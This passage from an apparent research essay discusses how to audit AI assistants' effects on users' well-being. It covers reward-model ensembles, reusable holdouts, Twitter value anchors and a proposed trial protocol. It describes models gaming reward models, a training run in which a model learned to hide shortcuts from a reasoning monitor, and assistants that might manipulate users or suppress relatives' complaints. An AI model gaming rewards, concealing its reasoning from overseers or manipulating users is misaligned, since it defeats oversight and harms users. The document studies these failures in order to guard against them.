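When Coste and colleagues picked the best of up to 12,500 drafts, both cautious rules prevented over-optimisation, even with a quarter of the training data deliberately mislabelled. In reinforcement learning, the rules also needed a small penalty on drift from the starting model to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

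Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models by fine-tuning each of five separately pretrained language models five times. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but reward models with different pretraining often disagreed about which of 16 drafts was best. On two of the tasks, they picked different drafts more than half the time. Ensembles that varied the pretraining were also harder to game than those that varied only the fine-tuning.

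Even the more varied ensembles did not stop the gaming. Summaries became too short when the researchers rewarded factual accuracy and too long when they rewarded quality, and assistants overused stock formats. The reward models all made the same mistakes, so no way of combining their scores could correct them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that adding models to an ensemble removes independent errors but brings the system closer to whatever bias the models share.

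The two experiments' results probably differ partly because Coste and colleagues' labels came from a gold model rather than from people. Random mislabelling affects each reward model a little differently, but if human raters favour long or flattering answers, every reward model trained on their ratings will learn to score those answers higher.

Eisenstein and colleagues also describe an early held-out measure from Bai and colleagues (2022), who split their preference data in two and trained a reward model on each half. They used one reward model to train a language model and the other to check it. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the language model moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that this gap understated the gaming because both reward models had the same pretraining.

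### How a channel leaks without training

A developer can keep a measurement out of the reward and still spoil it by using it to choose between versions of an assistant. Suppose a company builds 20 versions, all equally good for users, and compares them by the average score each gets from users' relatives. If each average has a standard error of 0.1 points, the top version will look about 0.19 points better than average through luck. Fresh data would expose this luck, but they would not help if some versions raise their scores by influencing relatives, for example by drafting cheerful messages to them. Choosing the top score then favours those versions, and a larger sample makes it more likely that one of them is chosen.

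A team that checks the relatives' scores each month and keeps whatever changes seem to raise them is slowly training on those scores by hand. Coste and colleagues had a mild version of this problem in their ensemble experiments, because they chose the drift penalty for each method according to its final performance on the gold model. The gold score was therefore no longer a fully independent check, though this probably mattered little because their results held up across a range of settings.

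Staff can also tune a system towards a held-out measurement without seeing any new scores. If engineers know that auditors will ask relatives whether the user seems withdrawn, they may teach the assistant to suggest a daily phone call home. That might be good advice, but the relatives' answers will then partly reflect the calls, and auditors will learn less from them about other aspects of the user's well-being.

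### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how badly held-out data can mislead when an analyst reuses it. They simulated an analyst with 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records, each with 10,000 attributes of random noise. The analyst kept the attributes whose correlations with a label agreed in both sets of data, then combined the strongest 500 into a classifier. It scored over 63 per cent on the held-out records, although no classifier could be expected to do better than 50 per cent on new data.

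Their remedy, Thresholdout, is an algorithm that controls the analyst's access to the held-out data. The analyst submits a quantity to check, and the algorithm compares its average in the training data with its average in the held-out data. If the two differ by less than a threshold, with some random noise added, the analyst gets only the training average. If they differ by more, the analyst gets the held-out average plus noise, and the algorithm deducts one from a fixed budget. It returns nothing more once the budget reaches zero. In the same simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false result.

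The method works because it releases very little information. Dwork and colleagues and *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also describe a simpler version that gives only yes-or-no answers. Suppose a test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly passing a harmful version. Four yes-or-no answers have 16 possible combinations, so the chance of wrongly passing the next version is at most 16 in 1,000, even if the developer adapts to each answer.

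Thresholdout doesn't require the analyst's estimate to come from training data. A developer could therefore predict that a new version will bring the average rating from relatives to 6.5 out of 10, and whoever holds the data could reply that the prediction is close enough or give a noisy correction.

The formal guarantee, however, requires about 5.7 million people for 20 versions, a budget of five corrections and 95 per cent confidence that every answer is within 1 point on a ten-point scale. Dwork and colleagues did not intend these settings for direct use and chose looser ones in their experiments. Surveying about 330 new people for each version, or 6,700 in all, would give the same assurance. The reusable holdout is better suited to thousands of quick checks than to a few important ones.

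Thresholdout also protects only against overfitting to a particular sample. The proofs assume that the held-out records are independent draws from the population the analyst cares about. If the relatives' liking for the assistant biases their answers, the average will be wrong in every sample, and Thresholdout will not correct it. If users' standards shift during the year, last year's answers no longer describe the same population.

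### An accident at Google

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning as well. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of the run to 36.4 per cent by the end.

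According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26 per cent more frequent. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26 per cent, 1,000 shortcuts at the start became 1,260 at the end, and the silent ones rose from 112 to about 459. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the cheating got worse.

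In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the process that set the penalty, the model mentioned cheating about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused it to stop mentioning it when the reasoning was visible. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, and written reasoning is evidence about a model's conduct, not about anyone's well-being. But penalising an assistant whenever a relative complained could suppress relatives' reports in the same way. Training would then favour anything that prevented complaints, including advice to tell the family less.

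### Possible channels for well-being

None of the obvious candidates fully meets all three conditions.

| Channel | What it could reveal | Error it may share with the evening rating | How the assistant could influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey three months later | Regret, lasting benefit | The user's standards, if the assistant has changed them | Persuading users that its advice worked |
| Relatives' reports | Withdrawal, lost sleep, quarrels | The user's own cheerful account of events | Drafting messages to relatives |
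| Health or work records | Illness, absence, missed appointments | Few | Discouraging visits to the doctor |
| Panel that reads conversations | Manipulation, bad advice | A liking for warm, flattering replies | Sounding caring while giving poor advice |

Delayed surveys are the easiest to collect and the least independent, because the same person answers both questions, though factual items reduce the problem.

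Relatives can notice things that users miss. Press reports cited by Anderson and colleagues describe people whose conversations with chatbots drew them into delusions. Families saw weeks of lost sleep, social withdrawal and growing grandiosity, and in some cases spouses and friends called the emergency services. The users themselves might have given the chatbots excellent ratings throughout. But relatives can also contribute to a user's problems, as a controlling partner does, and the loneliest users may have nobody who could report on how they are doing.

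Records have the most independent errors but are hard to interpret. Fewer visits to the doctor could mean users are healthier or that the assistant has talked them out of going. Panels can judge individual conversations closely but don't know how users' lives went afterwards.

Every measurement channel needs a long-running comparison group of people who don't have the assistant. Without that group, a developer can't tell whether users' sleep got worse because of the assistant or because of a hard winter. The group is difficult to maintain for years because its members can start using another company's assistant.

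Relatives' reports and a few factual records look like the most useful pair, since their errors are largely unrelated. Whichever measures are chosen, they have to stay out of the reward. Facebook's user panel could have been a good independent check on its new ranking, but the company trained the ranking on the panel's answers. Partnership on AI points out that any metric may be useful for only a limited time once it becomes a target.

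### Inferring value from an anchor

An anchor can also help a developer interpret signals that are individually ambiguous. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) did this for Twitter notifications in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*. They wanted to estimate the probability that a user valued a notification, given everything the user did with it. Their anchor was the "See less often" button, which they assumed users never press on a notification they value.

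In an invented example, half of all notifications are worthless to the people who get them, and users press the button on 1 per cent of notifications overall. They never press it on valuable ones, so they must press it on 2 per cent of the worthless ones. If they press it on only 0.2 per cent of the notifications they reply to, about a tenth of those notifications are worthless and the rest have value.

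This calculation can go wrong if a behaviour makes people more likely to use the button. For example, people often open a notification to find out what it is, then press the button if they dislike it. Suppose users press it on 1.2 per cent of the notifications they open. The same reasoning would imply that 60 per cent of opened notifications are worthless. But if users press it on 4 per cent of the worthless notifications they open, the worthless share is only 30 per cent. Milli and colleagues had this problem with real data. Their model at first treated most behaviours, including clicks, as signs that a notification had less value than average. It gave sensible results only after they allowed for the effect of behaviour on button use.

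In the final model, the probability that a user valued a notification was 0.65 after a click, 0.84 after following a link and 0.93 after a reply, compared with an assumed 0.50 for notifications in general. To estimate how value affects behaviour, the researchers compared notifications sent at random with ones chosen by an algorithm, and assumed that the random ones had no value. That is a strong assumption, so the figures are more reliable for ranking the signals than for measuring their exact strength.

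Milli and colleagues rejected the "Favorite" button as an anchor because people also use it to bookmark posts or to end a conversation. They list five kinds of evidence that a measure is valid: its content, the thinking behind people's answers, the relationships among its parts, its relationship to outside measures, and the consequences of using it. They tested only the relationships among the parts, and they had already revised the model to make those relationships sensible, so the good result is weaker evidence of validity.

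An anchor that determines a reward is not held out of training. A system trained on the inferred value would earn more reward by discouraging people from pressing "See less often", which an assistant could do by making users feel rude for complaining. The developer would then need a separate measure to check the anchor.

### Benchmarks of how models behave

Some newer benchmarks have names that suggest they measure people's lives. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, tested ten models on 809 metrics, such as whether a model helps a student reason towards an answer or just supplies it. A language model judged 48,540 simulated conversations, six per model for each metric. The models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7 per cent of the relevant evaluations but avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1 per cent. They did worst at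 supporting users' learning.

These results are useful for finding faults before release. The metrics draw on published research and expert advice, and in 83.3 per cent of the cases that human experts reviewed, most of them agreed with the automated judge. But none of the conversations made a real user's life better or worse. The scores describe conduct that researchers expect to help or harm people, and researchers still need to test whether users of high-scoring models end up better off.

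The Flourishing AI Benchmark tests language models with 1,229 questions across seven areas, including close relationships, health and meaning, and also uses language models as judges. It combines the area scores with a geometric mean, so a model can't easily offset a very low score in one area with high scores in others. A model that scores 80 in six areas and 20 in the seventh would get about 66, compared with 71 for an ordinary average. The geometric mean is a sensible way to discourage neglect of any area, but it still averages scores for a model's answers.

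Neither benchmark would work well as a held-out measurement. Developers can study the published metrics and train towards them, and a language model that judges the answers may score them much as the reward model used in training does.

### A protocol

The following protocol combines the designs above, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It assumes a company that trains an assistant on evening ratings and wants to release a new version.

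1. Before training, the company lists every signal it will use for training or for choosing between versions. An outside body, such as a university, then selects at least two other channels, here relatives' reports and a short list of facts about sleep, work and time with friends. The company knows what kinds of channel these are but not the exact questions or dates.
2. The outside body recruits volunteers and randomly gives them the new version, the current version or no assistant. It alone holds the answers and the list of who is in each group.
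3. Both sides agree in writing on the results that would stop the release, and the company freezes the new version before the trial starts.
4. After three months, the outside body analyses the data once. It tells the company only whether the version passed.
5. If the version fails, the company doesn't release it. It may then ask to see the detailed results, but the questions it sees become ordinary development data, and the outside body replaces them before the next trial.

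The stopping rule needs to cover both gaming and harm. For gaming, the outside body can use the ratio from the earlier two-rating example, where a real gain of 1 point in mood goes with a gain of 0.8 in relatives' ratings. If the new version raises mood by 0.6, relatives' ratings should rise by 0.48. The agreed rule might stop the release if the whole 95 per cent interval for the relatives' gain lies below 0.24, half the expected rise. With a measured gain of 0.12 and a standard error of 0.05, the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.22, so the release stops. The version may have brought benefits that relatives can't see, so the company can propose a further trial with a measure better suited to detecting them.

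For harm, the rule might require confidence that no held-out measure has fallen by more than 0.2 points. With the same standard error, a version that makes no difference would pass this test on any one measure about 98 per cent of the time. With a tighter limit of 0.1 points, the same version would fail half the time, and the company would soon want to abandon the rule. The company would need a larger trial to use the tighter limit.

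Averages would still miss severe harm to a few users, so a panel should also read a random sample of conversations and be able to stop the release if it finds serious manipulation. The outside body should also count people who drop out, and treat a much higher dropout rate in the new version's group as a failure until it knows why they left.

### The price of withholding good data

Anderson and colleagues' argument for training on long-term outcomes is also an argument against this protocol. A developer who keeps the best evidence about people's lives out of training, and trains on thumbs-up ratings instead, may end up with a model that flatters users even though it is well audited.

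The objection is right about withholding everything, but a company could train on some delayed outcomes, such as regret, and keep back others that rely on different people or records. Withholding the regret answers of a random fifth of users would make estimates from the remaining data only about 12 per cent less precise, but it wouldn't solve the problem, because users whose standards the assistant has changed would be in both groups. The company has to keep a whole kind of measurement out of training, so the assistant misses whatever it could have learned only from that measurement.

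Part of this drawback is temporary. Once the outside body retires a set of questions, the developer can train later versions on the answers. And if relatives' reports were the only way to teach an assistant not to isolate people, training on them might be worth losing them as a check. The developer would then have no independent evidence that the training had worked, and should limit the assistant's use until it found another source of such evidence.

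Privacy is a harder problem for relatives than for users, because relatives never chose to use the assistant and their reports describe somebody else. Users and relatives should both consent, and a user should be able to refuse without losing access. Keeping individual answers from the company protects both the participants' privacy and the held-out measurement. The noise in Thresholdout comes from differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one person's data can affect a published result. However, people who agree to share health records or nominate a relative may differ from those who refuse, and those who refuse probably include some of the users an auditor most needs to hear about.

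The direct costs are modest for a large company. A standard error of 0.05 requires about 3,200 people per group, or 9,600 for three groups. If each relative's report cost $10, one round would cost $96,000, plus the expense of running the trial. The three-month delay is probably a bigger problem for a company that updates its assistant every few weeks. It could run the full trial only for changes to the reward or to the assistant's manner, and have just the panel review routine updates. The outside body would have to decide which updates are routine, since OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own.
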